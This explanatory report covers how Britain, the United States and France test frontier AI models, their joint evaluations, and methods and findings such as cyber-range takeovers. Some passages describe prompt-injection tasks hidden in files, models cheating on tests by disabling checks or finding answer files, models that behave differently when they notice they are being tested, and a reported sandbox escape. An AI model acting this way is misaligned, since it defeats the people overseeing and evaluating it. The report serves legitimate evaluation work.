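France took another year and a half to launch the research programme that Le Voyer described in early 2025. Inria announced it on 22 September 2026, with €13.5 million from France 2030 to study how to evaluate the safety and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). That should pay for a good number of doctoral students and researchers, but it is much less than the British institute receives in one year.

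Political attention rose in the autumn. Loupia (2026), in *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace*, reported that Macron devoted a whole meeting of his defence council to AI on 14 October. Loupia also noted that new security duties for French companies still depended on a cybersecurity law that, almost two years after the EU's deadline, the National Assembly had not debated in full session.

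INESIA had made few technical results public before 7 December 2026, when it presented its first major set to researchers and security officials at a conference. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) describes this as an attempt by France, which is far behind the United States and China in building models, to gain influence over AI safety.

ANSSI, Inria and PEReN published a technical report on AI and cybersecurity. According to *L'ANSSI a confié un tunnel routier et le noyau Linux* (Boero, 2026), their tests included flaws in the Linux kernel (the core of a widely used operating system) and a replica of a road tunnel's control system, and the models performed impressively in some respects but struggled in others. The choice of a tunnel reflects ANSSI's responsibilities, since a model that can take over ventilation fans could endanger people as well as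 data.

ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* lists three other areas of work. INESIA studies AI agents, measures how much sensitive biology and chemistry knowledge a model shares, and examines how models respond to competing accounts of public events. The work on competing accounts supports French efforts to detect foreign propaganda. ANSSI describes the biology work as measuring what a model reveals, which is easier to test than whether the information would help someone make a weapon.

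These subjects are much closer to the British and American programmes than Le Voyer's description of early 2025 suggested. ANSSI may give a slightly one-sided picture, because it is a security agency and the conference focused on national security. On the same day, ANSSI, Inria and PEReN joined the French data protection authority in releasing PANAME, a free tool for checking whether a model has retained personal data (Lausson, 2026, *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*). Privacy matters under European law whether or not a model threatens national security, and any company can use the tool on its own models.

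For 2027, INESIA plans to improve its evaluation methods, follow the diagnosis of AI incidents and work more closely with French and foreign evaluators. It also wants "sovereign" skills in adversarial methods, meaning French experts who can attack a model to find its weaknesses. When ANSSI set out these plans, it mentioned no agreement giving INESIA access to models before release.

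## Why do the three programmes differ, and what do they do together?

By late 2026, Britain, the United States and France were all testing foundation models for security risks, but they had set up very different bodies to do it.

| | UK institute | US centre | INESIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Study serious AI risks with security implications | Find "demonstrable" national security risks, compare American and foreign models, oppose burdensome foreign rules | Evaluate reliability and performance, secure advanced models, support regulation |
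| Host body | The technology department, which merged with the business department in July 2026 | NIST, the standards agency in the Commerce Department | None of its own; a security secretariat and an economy ministry directorate steer it |
| Legal form | Directorate inside a ministry | Centre inside an agency | Partnership of four public bodies, with no legal personality |
| Resources | £66 million a year in 2025 and over 100 technical specialists; £120 million more announced in October 2026 | About $10 million a year | Staff of the four members, plus €13.5 million for a research programme |
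| Access to unreleased models | Yes, by voluntary agreement | Yes, by voluntary agreement with five developers | None announced |
| Publication of results | Regular | Stopped in 2026 | Little before December 2026 |

These differences could come from where the leading developers are based, whether a binding law applies to them, or what kind of institution each government already had. Each of these causes explains only part of the differences.

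### Developers, laws and institutions

The location of developers explains neither the size of the programmes nor their access to models. Britain's programme is much larger than the American one, although most leading developers are American. Britain also tests models before release, though it has no general-purpose developer of its own, while France has Mistral but has announced no early access.

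Where developers are based helps explain what each government wanted from testing. France had a young company to protect, while the Trump administration wanted to know how American models compared with those of foreign adversaries. Britain had less to lose if a developer's model did badly in a test, since the developer was probably foreign, but it also had less power over the companies.

The law shapes France's programme more than the other two. INESIA has the broadest remit of the three because it works under the EU's AI Act. Under the act, the European Commission supervises the developers of foundation models, so France has less reason to seek its own agreement with OpenAI or Google. Britain and the United States have no comparable national law.

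The AI Act can't explain why INESIA is so small, because a government that expected to help apply a strict law could just as well have built a large laboratory. Differences in legislation also can't explain why the British institute publishes its results and the American centre has stopped doing so, since neither country has a law on the subject.

The institutions each country already had best explain how its evaluation body works. Britain could staff its new unit with specialists in frontier models. In the United States, NIST had expertise in measurement but relied on other departments for knowledge of weapons. The French laboratories stayed close to their existing work. LNE and Inria produced a language ranking, and ANSSI ran tests on a tunnel's control system.

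Governments still had some choice. Britain also has a national measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, and ministers could have given it the job. But they had only about five months to prepare for the Bletchley summit and were willing to spend a lot of money. With more time, they might have done what France did.

The American case offers a cleaner test, because the centre changed while other conditions stayed much the same. Between 2024 and 2026 the leading developers remained American, Congress passed no law requiring tests, and NIST remained the host, but the centre took on new aims, changed its name twice and stopped publishing. The change of president is the obvious explanation for the first name change and the new aims, and probably for much of the rest. The three causes therefore explain how the programmes began better than what they do now. Three countries are too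 few to support a much stronger conclusion.

### Security as common ground

In February 2025 the three governments were publicly divided over the Paris AI summit. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggested that Britain's refusal to sign the summit's declaration might show a willingness to defend the legacy of the Bletchley summit.

Since then, the French programme has become more like the British one, and much of INESIA's recent work is on security subjects that the other two bodies covered earlier. France still does more work outside security, for example on privacy.

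The models' own capabilities are probably the main reason for this. Once companies had models that could break into networks, every government with a cybersecurity agency had a reason to test them. Security is also the easiest way to justify a state laboratory, because it appeals to governments of the left and right. The disadvantage of this focus is that government testers give little attention to harms such as discrimination in hiring unless a law requires them to.

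### An international network that dropped "safety"

The three countries also work together through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a network of public evaluators. They launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with Australia, Canada, the European Commission, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore, according to the network's *Mission Statement* (2024). China is not a member. France was able to join ten weeks before it launched INESIA because the network admitted "government mandated offices" as well as institutes.

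After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The trade press noted that the new name omits "safety", as in MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*.

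Britain and the United States had already removed "safety" from the names of their own bodies. Removing it from the network's name probably made it easier for the Trump administration to remain a member. The new name is also more accurate, since the members compare ways of measuring models and do not rule on whether a model is safe.

### Testing models in ten languages

Most developers write and test their safeguards mainly in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test that members ran to find out whether the safeguards also work in other languages. Singapore led the test, and every member except the United States took part.

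The testers chose two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, and 699 English prompts from public collections. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Some were harmless, so that a model couldn't do well by refusing everything. The members then had the prompts translated into nine languages, including French, Japanese, Telugu and Kiswahili. A full set would be 6,291 translations, but some languages received only part of it.

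Singapore ran the prompts through both models. A third model judged whether each answer was relevant and avoided enabling harm, and human reviewers in the participating countries then judged the same answers. When the reviewers disagreed with the third model, the human judgement counted.

The safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English, although every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Even Mandarin Chinese and Japanese lagged, though developers have plenty of training text in both. The safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks and strongest at protecting intellectual property. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions. A program that only looked for warnings would wrongly count such an answer as safe.

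The size of the test gives some idea of which differences to take seriously. If a model answers 80% of 699 prompts acceptably, the standard error (the typical error from having only a sample of possible prompts) is

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 699) ≈ 0.015

or about 1.5 percentage points. A gap of ten points between two languages is therefore unlikely to be chance, whereas a gap of two or three easily could be. This calculation leaves out errors in translation and judgement, which may well be larger. Some translated prompts still contained English names, most languages had only a few reviewers, and the reported results come from one run per language. Vij and colleagues accordingly present the results as indicative and put more weight on what they learned about method. They recommend that testers rewrite prompts for each culture instead of translating them literally.

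The next joint test dealt with AI agents, which can carry out harmful acts as well as describe them. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, led by Singapore, and another on cyberattacks, led by Britain. The first strand used 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks. In some, the user asked for something plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user made an innocent request, but a file the agent had to read contained hidden instructions to send the user's money or private data to a stranger.

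A third group of tasks tested judgement. For example, a user might ask the agent to publish a file of posts that includes one containing a password. The agent passed if it left the password out or asked what to do, and failed if it refused the whole job. The tools were fake, so no money moved and no post appeared online, which made the test safe but less realistic.

The United States was also absent from the agent test, but it remains a member of the network, and the network's written guidance draws heavily on a NIST document.

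### What the members agree on

In February 2026 the members set out a list of key practices they agreed on and questions that remained open. The agreement concerned automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. NIST described the list in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, and the UK AI Security Institute published its own version, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

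The members turned this into their first joint guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), completed around a meeting in Seoul in July. It advises testers to define exactly what they are measuring before they start. Testers should grade every model by the same criteria, but may word the questions differently for different models when they want to see the best each can do. They should also compare the automated grader's marks with human judgements on a sample of answers.

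Three members then wrote papers that build on the questions left open in February. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises them:

- Singapore asked how to test a whole AI system, with its tools and filters, instead of the model alone.
- Canada asked how much evaluators should publish. It argued for openness about aims and methods, but would keep back dangerous details such as biological test data and working jailbreaks.
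- INESIA asked what to do first when money and time are short. It advised testers to start with the decision that a result will inform, and to run cheap tests before deciding whether a deeper one is worthwhile.

INESIA's question suits a body without its own staff. Canada's answer is awkward for the US centre, which has stopped publishing.

The members have so far agreed on the easier part of the work. The July guidance does not cover tests of agents, safeguards or propensity, studies of how much a model helps people, or how to interpret results. These omissions include most of what worries the three governments. Starting with automated tests made sense because new evaluators are likely to run them first, but two institutes could follow the guidance carefully and still disagree about whether a model was dangerous.

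### What countries without frontier developers gain

Australia, Kenya and Singapore have no frontier developers, and they can't inspect most of the leading models without a company's permission. The joint tests give them practical experience, which teaches a country more than reading another government's report. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) explains that Australia drew on researchers from Data61, part of its national science agency. Australia also repeated the Mandarin test itself to see whether a slightly different computer setup changed the results.

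These countries also get tests that fit their own populations. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the agent test, such as phishing and impersonation, and the members tested models in Kiswahili. A company in California has little commercial reason to run such tests well. A scientific panel backed by the United Nations found in November 2026 that models perform far worse in many languages and can be less safe in them, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

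Singapore has gained the most influence. It led the multilingual test and half of the agent test, and ran them on Moonshot, an open-source testing tool. Although Singapore has a small population and no frontier developer, other governments now use methods it helped write.

These countries don't get control over the models. Kenya could take part in the multilingual test on equal terms because anyone could download the two models, but it was learning about weaknesses in models that people already used. Membership doesn't oblige a company to show Kenya its next model or to fix the Kiswahili safeguards in the current one. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued in November that a country should be able to cut off a model in an emergency, as a condition of buying it. A small country would find it hard to win such a term alone, but a large group of buyers might succeed.

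### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron tried to assemble a larger group on 9 November 2026, when he hosted about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers in Paris and by video. They produced a declaration, set out in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, clearer responsibility for harm, and faster warnings about serious incidents. They also agree to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format, and recognise that the existing network can help make results comparable.

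The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The list stayed open, and by the next day the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also included Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Two weeks later Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

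Britain's signature matters because Britain had rejected the previous Paris declaration, partly for neglecting national security. The new text names cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. At the meeting, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute and said Britain would work on international AI standards when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026).

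The United States and China were the most important countries that did not sign, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion. Google and Meta had not signed by 10 November either. Testing of Google's models can continue under the company's separate arrangements with the British and American bodies. But the promise to publish findings does not bind the US government, whose centre had already stopped publishing.

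The French group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak. The text supports that criticism, because it contains no deadlines and no shared limit on the risks a company may take. Developers promise to support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices. A company that already lets a government test its models could reasonably say it need do nothing more. The promise to build mechanisms for shutting models down is firmer, since it covers training and internal use as well as public release, but the signatories named nobody to check those mechanisms.

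In a video message to a United Nations summit on 23 November, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the declaration's principles before they can sell in a market. The declaration contains no such rule, but the EU could plausibly impose one, because few large developers would want to lose its customers.

### The United Nations' call for a global framework

At the same summit, which the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown, UN secretary-general António Guterres made a broader appeal for governments to begin talks on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework" and develop it within a year. The framework would include common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that can't yet do this work, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

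The next day the UN Secretary-General took the argument to the Security Council. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he asked for common ways to evaluate and verify risks, and compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, where governments hold the makers to account. The comparison is a good one, but those industries took decades to earn public trust, and he was asking governments to agree on a framework in twelve months.

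The UN can reach countries that the other groups leave out. China belongs to it but not to the network of evaluators. Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at the UN's first dialogue on governing AI, in July 2026, had never taken part in a discussion of the subject. A framework that suits all of them will be harder to negotiate than guidance among ten members who already run tests, and it could easily be as vague as the Bletchley Declaration. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade the United States and China to take part.

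## How is a government evaluation carried out?

Suppose a developer plans to release a new model in a few weeks and has agreed to let a government body test it first. The testers want to know whether the model could break into a small company's network without expert help. They have to agree on access with the developer, turn the question into tasks, get the model to perform as well as it can, and work out how much they can conclude from the scores. Testers follow the same steps for other dangers, such as chemical weapons, though the tasks are very different.

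### Agreeing access

At a minimum, a developer can give testers the same access as customers, through a chat window or a programming interface. Testers then have to work within the product's filters and usage limits. A refusal shows that the safeguards worked, but not whether the model could have done the task. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that usage limits may leave testers with too few results for sound statistics.

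For a capability test, the most useful thing a developer can provide is a "helpful-only" model, which it has not trained to refuse harmful requests. The developer can also switch off the filters around the model. Testers still need the ordinary version to check the safeguards.

Charnock and colleagues call all of this black-box access, because testers can send requests and read the answers but can't look inside the model. With grey-box access, they can also see some internal signals, such as the probability of each possible next word, and train the model further on their own data. With white-box access, they can inspect and change everything that happens inside it.

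Testers save a lot of work if they can see the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers. If a model picks the right option in a multiple-choice question 30% of the time, testers who see only its answers need more than 200 tries to estimate that figure with a standard error of three percentage points, while those who see the probabilities can often read it directly. Further training can also bring out an ability that safety training has hidden but not removed.

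Developers can also share information, such as what they trained the model on and how their own tests went. If a company's engineers got the model to succeed twice as often as the government's testers did, the testers know that their method was too weak. Even a yes-or-no answer can help. For example, OpenAI confirmed to METR, an independent testing group, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

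Companies have good reasons to be careful about access, because a dishonest tester could use a helpful-only model in a real attack, and internal signals can reveal a model's size and design to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, giving testers temporary accounts or inviting them on site. White-box access is the hardest case, because the privacy tools that would make it safer are still too slow and cumbersome for routine use on large models. Anthropic and OpenAI went beyond basic access when they gave the UK AI Security Institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards for its joint work with the US centre.

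Testers often get very little time. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the British institute and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, build tools for the particular model or rerun tests that went wrong. But if testing takes longer, the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, so the version tested may differ from the one that customers get.

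### Turning a threat into tasks

Testers have so little time with a model that they need most of their tests ready before they receive it. The AI Security Institute spent thousands of hours building test suites for cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards and effects on society.

Before testing whether a model can break into a small company's network, the testers have to decide how good the company's defences are, whether the model starts with a stolen password, and what counts as success. They can then divide the attack into steps, such as finding a weak machine, getting into it, moving to other machines and reaching the customer records. Giving the model a separate task for each step shows where it gets stuck.

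NAAIMES recommends that testers preregister their work by writing down and approving their experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they start using the model. This makes it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result afterwards.

The tasks also have to be of the right difficulty. If every recent model solves all of them, or none solves any, evaluators can't use the scores to tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. It also helps to have people attempt the same tasks, because a 10% success rate is low if experts manage 90% but high if they manage 5%.

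Testers have to keep some tasks secret because developers train models on text from the internet, so a model may have seen a published task and its solution. In the British institute's early months, the technology trade association techUK (2024) reported that the institute would keep its detailed methods confidential to prevent manipulation. In July 2026, NIST began a programme that grades models on data they have not seen. The programme will start with models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test*.

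### Tasks, solvers and scorers in Inspect

The UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs develop *Inspect*, free software that anyone can use to write and run such tests. Its documentation defines a task as a combination of a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset holds the questions or challenges, each with its correct answer. The solver is the procedure that produces the model's answer, and the scorer marks it.

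| Part of the task | Question set | Hacking challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Questions with model answers | Challenges, with the files and hidden flag for each |
| Solver | Sends each question to the model once | Lets the model run commands, read the results and continue |
| Scorer | Uses a language model to compare the answer with the correct one | Checks whether the answer contains the flag |

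One example in the documentation is a set of questions about computer security, such as how a website should store passwords. A correct answer could be worded in many ways, so a language model marks the answers. By default, the model under test marks its own answers. A careful tester would choose another model as the grader.

In the hacking example, the model works as an agent. It reads the challenge, writes a command, sees what the command did and decides what to try next. The example allows 30 messages and three attempts to submit the flag. These limits stop an agent from running forever, but they also affect the score, since a model might have found the flag on its fortieth message.

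The agent's commands run in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment meant to keep the model from affecting other computers. A sandbox can fail, and PYMNTS notes that NIST's programme followed reports that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

Because the three parts are separate, testers can run an old dataset on a new model, or replace a simple solver with a better agent, without rebuilding the whole test. Another institute can also run the same task and see whether it gets the same result.

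### Getting the model to do its best

The first score is often lower than the model's actual ability. The model may misread the instructions, run out of messages or refuse to take part, and a table of results would show all of these as failures. During elicitation, testers read the records of what the model did, then reword the instructions, give it better tools or allow it more time to reason.

Testers risk adjusting their methods to suit the particular tasks they have, much as a teacher might coach pupils for one exam. NAAIMES therefore recommends dividing the tasks into separate groups. Testers use two to five tasks to explore how the model behaves and 70 to 80% of the set to improve their methods. They keep the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score and don't look at those tasks until they have settled on a method.

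With 100 tasks, the testers might have only 22 left for the final score. If the model solves about half of them, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 22) ≈ 0.11

or about 11 percentage points. A fair test therefore costs a lot of precision when the set is small. NAAIMES calls its percentages a rule of thumb, since testers with thousands of tasks don't need most of them for tuning.

How much effort testers should put into drawing out a model's capabilities depends on the attacker they have in mind. A foreign intelligence service could spend months improving a model's performance, whereas a teenager would probably use it as released. A score obtained with a simple setup is therefore weak evidence of what the intelligence service could do.

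A high score can also be wrong if the model cheated. It may look up the solution online, find an answer file left in the sandbox, or switch off the check it is supposed to pass. NAAIMES advises testers to keep complete records and use another model to scan them for cheating. People should check a sample of the scanner's results. Testers should also watch for signs that the model has detected that it is being tested, because it may then behave differently.

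The computer setup can make a model look less able than it is. For example, a company or laboratory may run a compressed version of the model or format its input incorrectly. A quick comparison with the developer's scores can reveal such problems before the testers waste a week of testing.

### How much ten tries can prove

A model can fail a task on one try and solve it on the next, so testers run each task several times. If it succeeds in c of n tries, the chance that at least one of k tries would succeed is estimated by

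1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries from n. Suppose the model breaks into the network in two of ten tries, and the testers want to know what an attacker could do with five. There are 252 ways to pick five tries out of ten, and 56 of them contain only failures. The estimate is therefore

1 − 56 ÷ 252 ≈ 0.78

So a model with an average success rate of 20% would give this attacker about a 78% chance of getting in. A simpler calculation, 1 − 0.8^5, gives 67%, but it tends to underestimate the chance when testers have estimated the 20% from a few tries. The formula behind the 78% figure can't be used for more tries than the testers ran, so ten tries can't show directly what an attacker would achieve with 50.

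The chance of at least one success matters more than the average success rate only if failed attempts take the attacker few resources and don't alert anybody.

Now suppose that all ten tries fail. It would be a mistake to conclude that the model can't do the task. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably consistent with ten failures, testers look for the rate p at which ten failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

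(1 − p)^10 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

The 95% upper bound is thus about 26%. A model that succeeds once in every four tries could still have produced this result.

Rarer successes are even easier to miss. If the true success rate is 5%, ten tries will all fail 60% of the time (0.95^10). With 50 tries, the testers would see at least one success 92% of the time.

| Tries | Upper bound on the success rate if every try fails | Chance of at least one success if the true rate is 5% |
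|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 40% |
| 20 | 14% | 64% |
| 50 | 6% | 92% |
| 100 | 3% | 99% |

This is a serious problem when a test window is short. If one attack on the simulated network takes 12 hours and the testers can run two at a time, they can make 28 tries in a week and 112 in four weeks. If every try fails, the upper bound on the success rate is about 10% after the first week and under 3% after the fourth.

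More computers would let the testers fit more tries into the same week. But somebody also has to read the records, notice when a tool was broken and start again, because even a hundred failures with a broken tool don't show what the model can do.

These figures assume that the tries are independent and that the success rate stays the same. They also apply only to the task tested, so 100 tries on one network don't show how the model would do on another. NIST has proposed statistical models that can account for differences between questions as well as chance variation between answers. It applied them to results from 22 frontier models on three question sets, and found that the statistical models often measured uncertainty more precisely than the usual methods.

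### Question sets

A question set is usually the quickest and cheapest kind of test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced draft guidance in January 2026, recommends such tests particularly for organisations that are short of time, expertise or money. It also says that these tests can't answer every question about a model.

The US centre chose chemistry for the first question set in its partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds testing tools. Scale released the set, DualChem, on 28 October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), experts assembled 600 questions and reviewers with doctorate-level knowledge checked them. The questions cover realistic chemistry that could be used for good or bad purposes. Earlier sets had focused on openly harmful requests, which are easier for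 a model to recognise.

Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. They typically answered about 50% correctly, and the best reached about 67%. With 600 questions, the standard error is about two percentage points, so the gap between the best models and the typical one on this set is too large to be explained by sampling error.

The results on safeguards were more worrying. The models often rated the seriousness of questions differently from the experts. Even when a model identified a question as potentially dual-use, it usually answered. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the models did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

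Scale's research lead said the team also wanted to study how much a novice could gain from a model. DualChem is weak evidence of this, because a model can answer an expert's question without being much use to someone who doesn't know what to ask. The novice might also have found the answer with a search engine. It is also hard to say whether 67% is alarming without knowing how trained chemists would score on the same questions.

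Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train models on them. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but it also makes the questions harder for outside chemists to check.

### Cyber ranges

To test whether the model in the break-in example can carry out an attack, testers need a cyber range, which is a simulated network. They build the network, give the agent a starting point and record how far it gets. A good score on a question set about computer security would not show that the model can carry out an attack.

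To attack a network, the model has to complete a series of steps in order. If it succeeds at each of ten steps 90% of the time and can't retry, it completes all ten only 35% of the time (0.9^10). Real agents can retry a step or find another route, so testers have to let the model attempt the whole attack rather than multiply its scores from separate tasks.

Partial progress is useful information because a model that regularly completes eight of the ten steps in an attack may need only a better tool or a little human help to finish. If testers report only complete attacks, they may not notice how close a model is until the next model succeeds.

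The designers of a cyber range decide how realistic it is. They may plant weaknesses that a well-run company would have fixed, or leave out the security staff who would normally notice an intruder. Success on such a network shows that the model can attack a poorly defended target, but is only weak evidence that it could attack a bank.

### Uplift trials

In an uplift trial, researchers give people a task and let a randomly chosen half use the model. The other half work with ordinary resources such as internet search. Because the groups are assigned at random, any large difference in their results probably comes from the model rather than from differences between the people.

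A trial with human volunteers is the most direct way to find out whether a model would help a novice do something dangerous. It is also slow and expensive, because it needs many volunteers and often a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, led the study, so it was not a government test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the study.

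The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, who all took a four-hour course on using language models. Then 77 of them got access to the internet and to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that ran without their usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. The participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus, over eight weeks. The staff who judged the work did not know which group had produced it.

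The main test was whether participants could complete the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The models seemed more useful for some parts of the work. In a cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059). People with models also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they did not finish. When the researchers combined all the tasks, they estimated that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely. But the 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a moderate drop in the chance of success to more than a doubling.

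This trial could have missed a real benefit from the models. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without a model and 40% with one, but hardly anyone in either group finished the core tasks. With so few successes, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The participants may also have used the models badly. About 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Models often suggested the wrong materials for one of the tasks, which a novice would struggle to notice. Better training, or a model from late 2026, could produce a different result. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate for the best models.

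On-screen tests have produced very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different tasks, and copying a correct answer from a screen is easier than keeping cells alive for several weeks. A government that relied only on the on-screen study would probably overestimate how much these models helped in a laboratory.

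A laboratory trial also takes too long to settle whether a company should release a particular model. The participants worked for eight weeks, longer than the EU code's 20 business days or the 30 days in Trump's 2026 order. OpenAI and Anthropic released newer models during the trial, and the results came out about six months after it ended. Governments could still run such trials occasionally to learn how well quicker tests predict what people can do with a model.

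Researchers are trying to make these trials more consistent. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) borrows standards from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering, and adds a principle on transparency and repeatability. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such trials. The solutions they describe include shared libraries of tasks, which would save each team from inventing its own.

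The US centre published draft guidance on 24 November 2026, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term. The draft is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. It is a useful addition if other countries adopt it, because the international network's July guidance left out uplift trials. The centre still publishes advice on method, although it has stopped publishing its findings on particular models.

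### Reporting to the developer and the public

The developer needs the most detailed report, because its engineers have to reproduce a problem before they can fix it. If the testers got past a safeguard, they should show exactly how they did it and test again after the repair. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that companies use the institute's findings to strengthen their safeguards.

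The public gets much less information. In 2024 techUK reported that the British institute would publish selected results and leave out commercial secrets and information that could harm national security. Neither exclusion prevents it from publishing how long the testers had, whether the safeguards were on, how many attempts they made and how uncertain the result was.

Readers need those facts to judge a reassuring result. A statement that "the model did not break into the network" could mean that it failed ten times in four days with its safeguards on, or that a helpful-only version failed 112 times in four weeks after experts had done their best to make it succeed.

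## What have the national programmes found?

Most of what the public knows from government tests of foundation models comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its most striking results show that models have become better at cyberattacks. In 2025 the models it tested usually stalled early in a simulated attack on a computer network, but by late 2026 two models could take over AISI's hardest test network without human help. The US centre has mainly published comparisons of Chinese and American models, and France's INESIA has published few results.

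### The first two years of British tests

In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. AISI published accounts of these tests that November and December. Both models are now far behind the frontier, so the tests matter mostly as a precedent. Until December 2025 AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

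The trends report covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. The AI Security Institute wanted to show the direction of progress rather than rank developers, so most of the report's charts show the best model available at each date. Unless otherwise noted, the institute ran each model on each task ten times.

In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks, which suit someone with less than a year's experience. Two years later they completed half. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete at least one task meant for an expert with more than ten years' experience. The length of the cyber tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling about every eight months. In May 2026 AISI reported that the doubling had sped up.

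Longer attacks were still too hard for the models. The attack on one cyber range had nine stages, and the institute published results for the first three. Models were getting better at the first stage but rarely completed the second or third, even when they attempted each stage separately.

The institute also warned that it may underestimate what models can do. After its engineers spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions for one leading model, the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The institute's scores are therefore better read as minimum estimates.

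### The first network falls

In 2026 AISI's most important tests used whole simulated networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a small company network of about 20 machines. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

In April, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. On separate expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

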